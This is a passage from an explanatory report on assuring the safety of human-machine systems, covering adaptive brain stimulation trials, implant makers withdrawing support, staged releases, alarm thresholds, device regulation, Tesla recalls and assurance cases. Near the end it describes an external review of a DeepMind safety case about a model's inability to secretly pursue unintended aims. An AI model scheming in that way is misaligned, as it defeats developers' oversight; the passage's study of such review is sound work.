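Doctors can bar the device from using an electrode contact that has caused trouble, but first they have to find out which one did. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* studied 22 patients whose mood had risen during the first adjustments after surgery. The position of the contact responsible correlated with the depth at which theta oscillations, a type of slow brain wave, had been strongest during the operation. All 22 patients had already had the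 reaction, so the study cannot show how well these waves would identify other patients at risk.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses all day, while an adaptive one adjusts them in response to signals from the brain. ADAPT-PD tested Medtronic's adaptive device at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for Medtronic, describe the methods in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*.

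The device measures brain waves of 8 to 30 cycles a second, which tend to be stronger when a patient's medication has worn off. In the fast mode, it moves the stimulation between a lower and an upper limit within a quarter of a second when the signal crosses a single threshold. The slow mode has two thresholds. Stimulation rises over a few minutes when the signal is above both, falls when it is below both, and otherwise stays the same.

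Doctors set the limits for each patient by finding the highest stimulation that controlled the symptoms with few side effects when the patient was off medication, and the lowest that was still enough when the patient was on it. Patients could pause the adaptive program at any time, which returned the device to the constant settings they had already lived with.

Limits set in this way can be much tighter than the tissue limit. *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* followed one patient with a different adaptive device. On one side of his brain, the current could vary from 2.6 to 3.9 mA, with 80-microsecond pulses. At that pulse length, the tissue limit would have allowed 22.5 mA for a contact of the usual size. The doctor's limits can also take account of effects on mood, if these appear while someone is checking for them.

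*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the results of a trial that enrolled 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both the slow and fast adaptive modes used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was on. The researchers assessed 40 people in the slow mode and 35 in the fast one. The main measure was the time each day when symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. The goal was for at least half of the participants to avoid a substantial loss of this time compared with constant stimulation. In the trial, 91% did so in the slow mode and 79% in the fast one.

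Those percentages depend on a threshold that the researchers chose post hoc, which counted any loss of less than two hours a day as a success. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, looked at individual results and found that 22 people had more good time than before in the slow mode and 13 had less. In the fast mode, 13 had more and 16 had less. The trial was also open-label, so participants' expectations could have affected their symptom diaries.

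The safety results were encouraging. All but one of the stimulation-related adverse events resolved while doctors were still adjusting the device, and there were no serious device-related events during the long-term follow-up. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 44 of the 45 people who entered that phase stayed on adaptive stimulation. But following 45 people for ten months gives only about 37 user-years, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious device-related events is about 8% a year. The trial also excluded people whose brain signals were too weak and those who tolerated neither mode.

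### Freezing the program or letting it learn

The adaptive device in ADAPT-PD varied the stimulation in response to brain signals, but it did not learn. The rule linking the two stayed as the doctor had set it, so the device is a useful example of what happens to a fixed program when the signals drift.

If the signal falls permanently below the threshold, the stimulation drops to its lower limit and stays there. If interference keeps the signal high, the stimulation stays at its upper limit. A large advantage of these limits is that in both cases the patient receives a current a doctor has already judged acceptable. But the doctor chose the upper limit while the patient was off medication, so it may be too strong after a dose. The lower limit may be too weak just before the next dose.

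Koeglsperger and colleagues report that the signals are generally stable over months to years, but vary enough that doctors need to review the thresholds periodically. Heartbeats and movement can also disturb the signal and cause wrong adjustments, and the built-in protection in current devices doesn't handle movement well. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, doctors had to correct such errors, among other problems. Six of the eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

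A program that keeps learning could adjust its own thresholds and save some visits to the clinic. But it could also reinforce its own errors, or change at a rate that makes the combined system of person and machine unstable. Whether to let it keep learning depends partly on how quickly the signals drift and how much work recalibration takes. Calibrating Casey Harrell's cursor decoder for about nine minutes a day would take about 55 hours a year.

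| Arrangement | When the body's signals drift | Effect on the safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen program | Performance falls until someone recalibrates it | Tests of the program still apply, but the person keeps changing |
| Updates at set times | Performance falls between updates | Each version needs checking, and the user may have to relearn |
| Continuous learning | The program may compensate within hours or days | Each version is short-lived, so the evidence must cover the learning procedure |

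Freezing a program permanently is rarely realistic. The National Academies conclude that systems in open environments need to keep collecting data and retraining, because they will encounter situations their designers did not foresee. An enforced limit makes this retraining safer because the limit still holds when the program changes. But it covers only the harms it was built to prevent. For example, a wheelchair with a new decoder could stay away from every wall and still be exhausting to use.

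For an implant, it seems best to adopt a new decoder only if it performs better than the old one on recent data, as Harrell's speech software does. The user should also be able to switch back to the old decoder immediately. But the old decoder becomes less accurate as the signals drift, and the user may forget how to control it, so someone has to test it regularly and replace it with a more recent version that worked well.

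### When the fallback fails

A fallback driver may have lost skill or stopped paying attention. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in the ten seconds a slow driver might need to take over, so the car must be able to slow down safely in the meantime. Sharifi mentions stopping on the shoulder as a fallback for an autonomous vehicle, but some roads have no shoulder, and stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash.

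Switching the machine off can also be harmful. Earlier adaptive stimulators could reduce their output to zero, and in at least one study this sometimes brought back the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. For this reason, ADAPT-PD set each patient's minimum stimulation at a level that still provided treatment. Kuncel and Grill report that tremor returns within minutes of switching a stimulator off, while slowness and stiffness can take up to an hour to return fully, so a five-minute test with the stimulator off would miss much of the harm.

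A monitor cannot prevent every harm by limiting the machine's output. A speech implant might produce "I want the operation" when the user means "I don't want the operation". Both are ordinary sentences, so a monitor could not block the wrong one without information about what the user meant. The implant can prompt the user to confirm each important sentence before it is spoken, but this slows conversation and works only if the user can respond.

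Dependence, lost skill and gradual changes in mood are harder still to prevent, because they can build up over thousands of outputs that are each harmless. The brain waves that guide current adaptive stimulators are only weakly and inconsistently related to mood, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues, so these devices cannot reliably monitor it. A hospital can instead limit exposure, for example by having doctors work some days without the software that marks polyps. The studies of endoscopists do not establish how much unaided practice would be enough to maintain skill.

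### When the maker withdraws

Second Sight, an American company, made retinal implants for people who had gone blind from an inherited eye disease. Its Argus II gave users a crude form of sight by sending images from a camera in a pair of glasses to a small wearable computer, and then to 60 electrodes on the retina. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that more than 350 people had received the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making the implants in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business.

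Users were left with hardware in their eyes and little support. One man's external computer broke, and he had to look for a replacement without the company's help. Another could not get its help when his doctors wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour. Enforced limits on the electrodes would not have helped either man, because the implants depended on spare parts, technical advice and staff that were no longer available. Removing an implant means another operation, so a user may reasonably decide to keep one that no longer works.

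A maker should therefore have an exit plan before the first operation. The plan needs to cover at least the following:

- The user needs a fallback that works without the maker's help, and should practise with it regularly. If an illness is advancing, someone must check that the user can still operate it.
- Doctors need instructions for stopping the device gradually where a sudden stop could cause harm, and for what to do if it stops anyway.
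- The maker should set aside money for support, removal and later check-ups, in a fund that its creditors cannot claim.
- There must be enough spare parts. If 300 people use an external unit and 5% of the units break each year, ten years of support will take about 150 spares.
- Any hospital should be able to get the information it needs to scan, operate on or treat the user, including the device's current settings.
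- An independent body should hold the software, passwords and designs, with the legal right to pass them to another company that can maintain the device.
- The plan should name who will answer users' calls, and state how much notice they will get before support ends.
- Users should be able to choose between keeping a disused implant and having it removed, after a doctor has explained the risks of both.

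The consent form should include the number of years of support the fund can pay for. An ethics committee can ask for proof of this money before it approves a trial. By the time a company is failing, it may have none left.

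## Releasing in stages and watching for change

A staged release limits how many people a slow or rare harm can affect before anyone notices it. The maker first releases the system to a few users for a fixed period, then to more only if the results meet conditions it set beforehand.

Strigini (2025) uses a calculation to show why it makes sense to start small. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance of a mishap is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. After 500 missions without a mishap, the probability that the analysis is wrong would fall from 10% to less than 0.1%.

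### Deciding in advance what stops the release

A plan for the wheelchair steered by a brain implant might look like this, with numbers that are only illustrations:

| Stage | Users | Length | Condition for the next stage | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 months | No serious harm; an explanation for every near miss | Any serious harm |
| 2 | 100 | 12 months | The same, and the first 20 users notice faults as quickly as they did a year earlier | Any serious harm |
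| 3 | 500 | Continuing | – | Any serious harm; seven or more minor injuries in a quarter |

The maker should set these rules before it sees any results, because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because its rate of false alarms differed between racial groups. The developer replied that it was fair by another measure. A company that has already built a thousand wheelchairs could similarly argue about whether four injuries are too many, so someone outside the company should decide.

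The plan also needs to define "stopping". Surgeons can stop implanting new devices immediately, but switching off the devices of people who depend on them could do more harm than the fault. The plan could have one trigger for pausing new operations, another for going back to earlier software and a third for switching the device off.

The length of each stage determines how much warning the first users can give the rest. If a harm appears only after four years of use and the second group starts a year after the first, the second group gets one year's warning at most. A small first group may give no warning at all. If the harm affects 1% of users a year once it starts to appear, there is only an 18% chance that anyone in a first group of 20 will suffer it during that year.

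### How much further use a safe period can justify

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how likely a system that has operated safely so far is to get through a limited further period without a mishap. They do not try to prove that the rate of mishaps is very low. The "confidence horizon" is the amount of further use for which this probability stays above a chosen level.

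In its simplest form, the method starts with P, the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the use so far without a mishap. If the next period contains k times as much use, the chance of getting through it safely is

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Because x is unknown, the method uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable value. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, which gives a 94% chance of no mishap. The least favourable value is intermediate because a much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next period too.

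The table gives the prior confidence that Bishop and colleagues calculate for several horizons.

| Further use, as a multiple of use so far | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A short extension therefore needs much less prior confidence than a long one. For a hundredfold extension, the initial period of safe operation adds almost nothing to the assessor's prior confidence.

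If the wheelchair's first 20 users have a safe year and P is 92%, the horizon at the 95% level is 100 user-years. That would cover the same 20 people for five years, 100 people for one year or 500 people for about ten weeks. The horizon therefore runs out sooner if the number of users grows. For vehicles that enter service at a constant rate, Bishop and colleagues show that the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period so far. With k = 5, this is 1.45 times the period so far, compared with five times for a fixed number of users.

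In one example, a maker runs five vehicles at a restricted site for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon drops from ten years to about ten months when production starts. If the maker adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

A prior confidence of 92% is plausible only for something simple, such as a well-checked braking mechanism in a mine or factory. Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for cars on public roads, so they suggest starting from a belief that the accident rate is very low. For a short time, this works like a belief that the car has no faults. If an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of no accident, then k, the ratio of new driving to past driving, is 3. The maker could run one test car for a month, three the next month and nine the month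 after. Those 13 car-months of experience would be enough to run the nine cars for another 4.3 months. Treating the low accident rate as zero faults is a good approximation for roughly the first 100 car-months.

The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that mishaps are independent, and that none has happened so far. One mishap removes all the confidence built up. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong sign of trouble. The method cannot be used later, when even an acceptably safe fleet will have some accidents.

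When a person and a machine work together, the hardest assumption to defend is that use will stay the same, because people may check the machine much less in year five than in year one. It seems safer to use the horizon to add new users than to let the first users continue far beyond the period tested.

Evidence also loses value when the setting changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving cars in which 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting has fewer difficult situations.

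### What to record

An investigator who finds a problem in year four will need records from year one, so the maker has to decide early what to keep.

| | What to record | Possible early signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Version, settings, hours of use, uncorrected signals, each time an enforced limit acts | The limit acts more often; calibration takes longer |
| Person | Unaided skill, attention, how often they check, health, reasons for not using the machine | Slower reactions; fewer checks; long unexplained gaps in use |
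| Joint result | Harms, near misses, errors and who corrected them | Errors take longer to correct; the person notices a smaller share of inserted faults |

Salako and Muhammad recommend linking each of the machine's decisions to the software version, the inputs it received and the conditions at the time, such as a dry city street by day at 10–15 metres per second. This lets someone judge later whether the decision was right. They cite a US field study of connected vehicles that recorded data ten times a second, along with matching video. Analysts later used the video to note the lighting, weather and manoeuvre.

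Such detail is harder to justify for a speech implant, because the inputs are someone's private conversations. The maker could keep counts of errors and corrections by default, and keep the words only when the user chooses to report a problem.

Safety researchers call measures such as near misses leading indicators, and counts of actual harm lagging indicators. Bishop and colleagues note that the main difficulty with leading indicators is establishing how they relate to real safety. There is little earlier work to draw on for monitoring changes in people. Vadlamani and colleagues list six kinds of monitoring after release, taken from a report by the US standards institute NIST. One kind covers how people understand, trust and respond to a machine, and they say that it has no good benchmarks and that it is unclear where to start.

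Some problems will not match anything on the list. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that a system cannot detect hazards missing from its own model of the world, so finding them requires measures outside the system. One such measure is a phone number that users and carers can ring to say "it feels different this week", provided someone reads the reports.

### Setting an alarm

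Suppose the 500 wheelchair users have minor injuries at a rate of 2 per 100 user-years, or an average of 2.5 a quarter. Later the rate doubles to 4 per 100 user-years, or 5 a quarter, perhaps because people have started to use the chair in crowded places. If injuries are independent, the chance of exactly j injuries in a quarter, when the average is m, is e^(−m)mʲ/j!. The maker can use this formula to compare alarm thresholds.

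| Injuries in a quarter that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm each quarter after the rate doubles | Average delay | Extra injuries by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2.3 years | 56% | 5 months | 4 |
| 6 or more | 6 years | 38% | 8 months | 7 |
| 7 or more | 18 years | 24% | 13 months | 11 |
| 8 or more | 59 years | 13% | 22 months | 19 |

With a threshold of seven, the alarm sounds falsely in about 1.4% of quarters, but it takes about a year on average to detect a doubling and has an 11% chance of failing to detect it for two years. A lower threshold detects the change sooner but causes more false alarms.

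The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff only spend a week reading the records, a false alarm every couple of years does little harm, and five injuries is a sensible threshold. If 500 people have to stop using their wheelchairs, five is far too low. A maker could use two thresholds, investigating after five injuries and pausing new operations after seven. But if alarms are usually false, staff may stop taking them seriously, as drivers do with warnings.

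Keeping a running total uses the data better. Each quarter, the maker adds the number of injuries and subtracts four, never letting the total fall below zero, and investigates when the total reaches four. This rule detects the doubling after about a year on average, roughly as quickly as the threshold of seven, but its false alarms are about 31 years apart instead of 18.

More users also make the change easier to see, and sooner. With 5,000 users and a threshold of 37 injuries, the false-alarm rate is about the same as before, and the alarm has a 98% chance of sounding in the first quarter after the injury rate doubles. But about 25 extra people will have been hurt by then, compared with 11 in the smaller group, which is a good reason to detect as much as possible while the group is small.

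The calculation is very sensitive to missing reports. If users report only half of their injuries, the doubled rate produces 2.5 reports a quarter, the number the maker expected. The alarm would then sound in only 1.4% of quarters, and the average delay would be 18 years. A campaign that encouraged people to report more could set off the alarm even if injuries had not increased.

Near misses can help here because there are more of them. If there are 20 for each injury, they would rise from 50 a quarter to 100, and a threshold of 67 would almost certainly detect this within one quarter with few false alarms. This works only if near misses and injuries rise together. A user who has stopped paying attention may have more near misses but notice fewer of them.

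### What implant studies leave out

Implant studies do not yet produce the records needed for this kind of monitoring across devices. The October 2026 review by Xing and colleagues cites an analysis of 112 studies of implants for movement, of which only 17.9% assessed clinical outcomes. Another count found 165 publications on 67 people with implants, so counting papers would greatly exaggerate the number of independent cases.

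The studies also report harms against different measures of exposure. BrainGate gives events over participant-days, while SWITCH, the trial of a device inside a vein, reports eight mild events in four people over a year. The touch-stimulation study also gives hours of stimulation and numbers of pulses. Xing and colleagues conclude that nobody can combine these into a single rate without knowing how often each person had an event and how long they actively used the device. A US database of reported device problems also lacks reliable figures for how many people use each device, but investigators can still use it to spot unexpected patterns.

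Follow-up is often incomplete as well. Papers may describe the last successful demonstration without explaining what happened when the person stopped. Xing and colleagues therefore propose one continuous record for each participant:

- Before surgery, it covers the person's illness, abilities, medication and support, and a fallback that someone has tested.
- At surgery, it lists the exact components and their final position.
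- During use, it adds the days since implantation, the hours of active use, the time spent on each version and any stimulation delivered, along with repeated checks of health, function, reliance and the burden on carers.
- For each harm, it follows the course from detection and treatment to the outcome.
- At the end, it states whether the person still uses the implant, has had it removed or has kept it switched off, or whether the team has lost contact.

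The proposal uses scheduled visits to catch slow drift and event-triggered checks to catch sudden problems that the visits could miss. A seizure or a new weakness needs medical attention at once. If only a technical measurement changes, staff first repeat it under the same conditions, then ask for a clinical review if the change persists or remains unexplained.

Nobody has yet shown that this proposal improves care. Xing and colleagues want hospitals to agree on definitions first, then test the record at several centres, and only later write rules for when to stop or remove a device. They would judge the record partly by missed events, false alarms and the work it creates for participants. A regular test with the device off would be a useful addition to the proposed minimum record, which does not list one.

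### Rules for updates and monitoring

Under a US law dated 29 December 2022, the maker of a medical device can get approval for some changes in advance. *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the official text on govinfo, states that a maker does not have to submit a supplemental application for a change that follows an approved plan. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the device must remain safe and effective, and the regulator can require new labels and performance checks, as well as notices if the device fails to work.

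Another clause prevents a series of small changes from lowering the standard. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Only the version that existed before the planned changes can serve as that earlier device, according to the statute's text on govinfo.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on software that uses AI. The agency first issued it on 4 December 2024 and issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Mondaq notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

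An implant maker could use such a plan to get approval for a retraining procedure, with tests that every new decoder must pass. The maker of a program that marks polyps might promise that each new version will find at least as many polyps in a set of recorded videos. That test would not reveal whether doctors had begun to search less carefully because the program had improved. A plan for a system that includes a person should therefore set a requirement for how well the person and machine perform together in real use, and ideally for how well the person performs alone.

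EU law puts more emphasis on monitoring. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, requires makers to collect and analyse safety and performance data throughout a device's life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. For devices in the highest risk classes, including powered implants, makers must also update a safety report at least once a year.

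Article 88 of the regulation comes close to requiring an alarm calculation. Makers must report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Their monitoring plan must state how they will detect such an increase and over what period. A maker that chose a threshold of eight in the wheelchair example could formally meet this duty and still take almost two years to notice that incidents had doubled.

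Once the rules take effect, Article 72 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor each system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The article does not specifically mention changes in users' skills or habits. Like the US law, the Act allows a learning system to change without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in the initial assessment.

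### Tesla's recalls

Surveillance of Tesla's driver assistance did find a problem in how drivers and cars worked together, but it took years. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. Since January 2018, Teslas using driver assistance had been in 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. NHTSA widened the investigation in June 2022. In December 2023, almost six years after the first of those crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings and checks on the driver.

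NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after examining 956 reported crashes, 467 of which it found relevant. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in 13 fatal ones. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak given how freely drivers could use the system.

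NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about every crash. Its cars usually sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, which happens in about 18% of the crashes that US police record. A car also needed a working antenna and a mobile signal to send the data. The crash rate with Autopilot on was therefore uncertain, so neither Tesla nor NHTSA could have relied on an alarm like the one for the wheelchair.

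It is not clear how well the remedy worked. When NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another into the recall because cars with the update were still crashing. It cited 20 such crashes in a letter to Tesla the next month. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The crashes do not show that the update failed, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash and the number means little without the distance driven.

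In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its newer system, Full Self-Driving, could roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In October 2025 the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of the system breaking traffic laws, some involving red lights. The new reports suggest that a fix to one version is weak evidence about later ones, though they do not prove that the first fix failed, because Tesla had changed the software greatly in between.

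A carmaker could learn more from a recall by sending the update to cars in random order. Carmakers often send updates in batches anyway, so this need not delay the remedy much. Crashes would be too rare for a quick comparison, since 467 in under six years is about seven a month. But many cars have a camera facing the driver, which the carmaker could use to compare, within a few weeks, how long drivers with and without the update looked away from the road.

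## Writing the safety argument and looking for what would defeat it

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone deciding whether to approve the next stage of a release may have good trial results, a proof about the brakes and a sensible monitoring plan, and still not know whether these are enough together. The assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects them. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) quotes the standard definition, which refers to "a given application in a given environment", so a case for using an implant in a clinic doesn't cover using it at home.

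The top claim in the case is the one the approver has to accept or reject. The writer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and at each step gives a reason why the smaller claims are enough. Suppose a maker argues that it has dealt with collisions, falls and infections, so its wheelchair is safe. This follows only if nothing else can seriously hurt the user. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments, call this kind of statement a side claim. It needs its own evidence, such as a systematic search for hazards. A claim that the writer accepts without justification is an assumption.

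### A fragment for a wheelchair steered by an implant

Suppose the first 20 users of the wheelchair steered by a brain implant have had a year at home without a serious harm. The maker now wants to add 80 more users, and its top claim is:

> For the next 12 months, it is acceptable for 100 people to steer this wheelchair with their implants in and around their homes, on level ground, at no more than 1.5 metres per second, with a trained carer within call.

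The claim covers the period after surgery, and the surgery itself needs a separate claim. Trial results, an enforced limit and monitoring each support a different part of the first claim.

| Part of the claim | Support | What the support leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Common harms are infrequent enough to accept | A year of use by each of the first 20 people | Rare harms; harms that start after the first year; people unlike the first 20 |
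| The chair will not hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the decoder does | A proof of the stopping rule in the separate braking mechanism; tests of the brakes and sensors | Moving people; steps the sensors miss; every harm other than a collision |
| If injuries rise or users become less alert, someone will notice and act | Injury alarms; a test with an inserted fault every three months; an outside person who can pause the release | The first people hurt; sudden changes; harms that nobody reports |

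The top claim also depends on a side claim that these three parts cover every serious harm, and they do not. There is almost no evidence against a rare serious harm other than a collision, since 20 user-years without harm are compatible with a rate as high as 15% a year. The writer should record this as a residual doubt, a known gap that someone has examined and decided to accept. The best reason to accept it is that the release is small, which limits how many people could be hurt. Someone outside the company should make that decision, and users should know about it before they agree to take part.

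### Assurance 2.0 and the weight of evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed stricter rules for writing and checking a case. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, which means that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Where a step falls short, the writer must mark the gap. This rule exposes the missing side claim in the wheelchair fragment.

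They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. For example, the claim might be that serious harms occur once per 1,000 user-years, and the evidence is the trial's 20 user-years without harm. If the claim is true, the chance of no harm in the trial was 98%. If the real rate were one harm per five user-years, the chance would be only 2%, and the measure is 0.96. If the real rate were one per 100 user-years, the chance would be 82%, and the measure is 0.09. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a common harm but very weak evidence against a rare one.

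In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgements such as "high" or "low" instead of exact probabilities. Making these judgements can reveal a badly worded claim. In one of their examples, a developer reports that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so the claim should be that it passed N tests in a row with no other failures. Similarly, a report that wheelchair users completed 10,000 journeys means little without the number they failed to complete.

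Calculating with probabilities can also show how doubt accumulates. If a top claim depends on 20 independent claims and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that all 20 are true is 36%. Such calculations help assessors compare two versions of a case or find its weakest part, but the final percentage deserves little trust. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute value of the result. They cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in a case and got implausible results from all of them.

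A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by whether they attack the claim, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. In Assurance 2.0, the writer must search for defeaters and record how each was handled. The writer may show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. The search is complete when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision, a demanding standard that nobody can be certain of having met.

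### Three defeaters and what to do about them

**The new users differ from the first 20.** Suppose 18 of the first 20 users had spinal injuries and two had ALS, but half of the people on the waiting list have ALS. The trial results are accurate, but they provide almost no evidence about people whose strength and health are declining. Two user-years without serious harm are too few to rule out even a rate as high as one serious harm per user per year.

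The best immediate response is to narrow the claim. For the next year, the maker could accept only people who resemble the 18 with spinal injuries, and keep the two existing users with ALS under closer supervision. Some people would have to wait, which is a serious drawback if their disease is advancing, so the maker should start collecting the evidence needed to admit them. It could begin by measuring, in a safe practice area, how quickly people with ALS can stop the chair. The proof about stationary obstacles still holds for every user.

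**The person has changed since the last check.** The braking mechanism does not protect someone who walks in front of the chair, so the user has to stop the chair. Suppose a test at the start of the year showed that the user could do this within one second, but nobody has tested them for six months. The result may now be out of date, even though it was sound at the time.

The right response here is to gather more evidence, because a new test takes an afternoon. Until the test is done, the carer could walk beside the chair. If the test shows that the user now takes two seconds to react, the chair will travel 3 metres before it starts to brake, instead of 1.5. The claim then has to become narrower for this user. Halving the top speed to 0.75 metres per second would bring that distance back to 1.5 metres and shorten the braking distance from 1.1 metres to 0.3. To prevent a recurrence, the maker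 could make each user's permission expire three months after their last test.

**An update has changed the decoder.** The case allows the decoder to retrain by an agreed procedure, but suppose the maker has installed a different design. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar problem, in which a developer uses evidence about the previous version of a system to support a claim about the current one. The old decoder's trial would have gone just as well even if the new decoder were dangerous. The two probabilities in the measure are therefore equal, and the trial has zero weight unless the maker can show that the relevant parts have stayed the same.

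The maker should withdraw the new decoder and return users to the old one until it has tested the replacement. If the old one no longer works well, the users need their fallback, such as a carer steering the chair. Narrowing the claim would not help, because the new decoder has not been through a trial with any group of users. Even the proof about the brakes needs checking. It assumes that a command arrives every fifth of a second, in which case the chair needs 1.43 metres to stop from top speed. If the new decoder sends a command only every half second, and the monitor checks the distance only when a command arrives, the chair needs 1.88 metres.

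Teams can easily lose track of these decisions when staff leave or a new version comes out. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. The record covers who found the defeater and how, the version and conditions it applies to, why it matters, what the team did about it and what risk remains. It also lists the events that should lead the team to reassess the defeater. For the second defeater, those events might include a fall, a new medicine or a change of carer. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two systems and leave wider testing to future work.

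### Looking for defeaters in how people use the machine

Some defeaters lie in how the user and the chair affect each other, and Larwood and colleagues offer a method to find them early in design. The analyst diagrams how the person and the machine each observe, interpret, decide and act, and marks every point where information passes between them. For each point, the analyst lists what could go wrong, adapts the list to the particular system, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

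Two sets of questions help with the list. The first is about whether people will use the output as the designer intended, use it wrongly, abuse it or ignore it. The second is about the machine's behaviour, including whether its errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and how well it works in conditions at the edge of its design.

For the wheelchair, the method would focus attention on the moment when the monitor brakes and the user feels the chair stop. A user who finds that it always stops in time may begin to drive straight at walls and let the monitor do the braking. This habit would make a downward step that the sensors can't detect more dangerous, because the user would expect the chair to stop. The maker could look for the habit by counting how often the monitor brakes for each user. Larwood and colleagues similarly suggest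 watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept a machine's advice. Their only worked example is an invented airport, so we don't yet know how many real failures the method would find.

In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) of the University of York reviewed 22 projects on the safety of robots and AI. They found that only one had applied a method for understanding the whole setting in which people would use the technology. That project, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, used observations and interviews to study the people, their tasks and tools, the organisation, the physical surroundings and outside influences such as regulation.

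A similar study of the wheelchair might find that agency carers change every few weeks and that nobody trains the new ones. The claim's condition of "a trained carer within call" would then be false in many homes, even though the chair and its user were working well. Preston and colleagues also found that projects used the term "human-centred" loosely. One project called its work human-centred because it predicted how drivers would take over from automation, but it did not study the wider system. Talking to users and other affected people was among the most common human-centred steps in the 22 projects, but this alone does not show how all the parts will interact. The York team plans to build a framework for human-centred assurance but has so far published only these early observations.

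### How an independent reviewer checks a case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a full review by outsiders. Google DeepMind had published an argument that one of its AI models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The subject is far from wheelchairs, but most of the steps would be the same:

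1. Each reviewer reads the case alone and lists concerns before hearing anyone else's.
2. The team establishes what decision the case supports, what system and surroundings it covers, what counts as harm and how long the case stays valid.
3. The reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare their list with the developer's.
4. They go through every step of the argument and record each defeater. In this review, two people took one branch each and then criticised each other's work.
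5. They check whether the cited evidence supports the claim, and search for counterexamples.
6. They write a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe enough.

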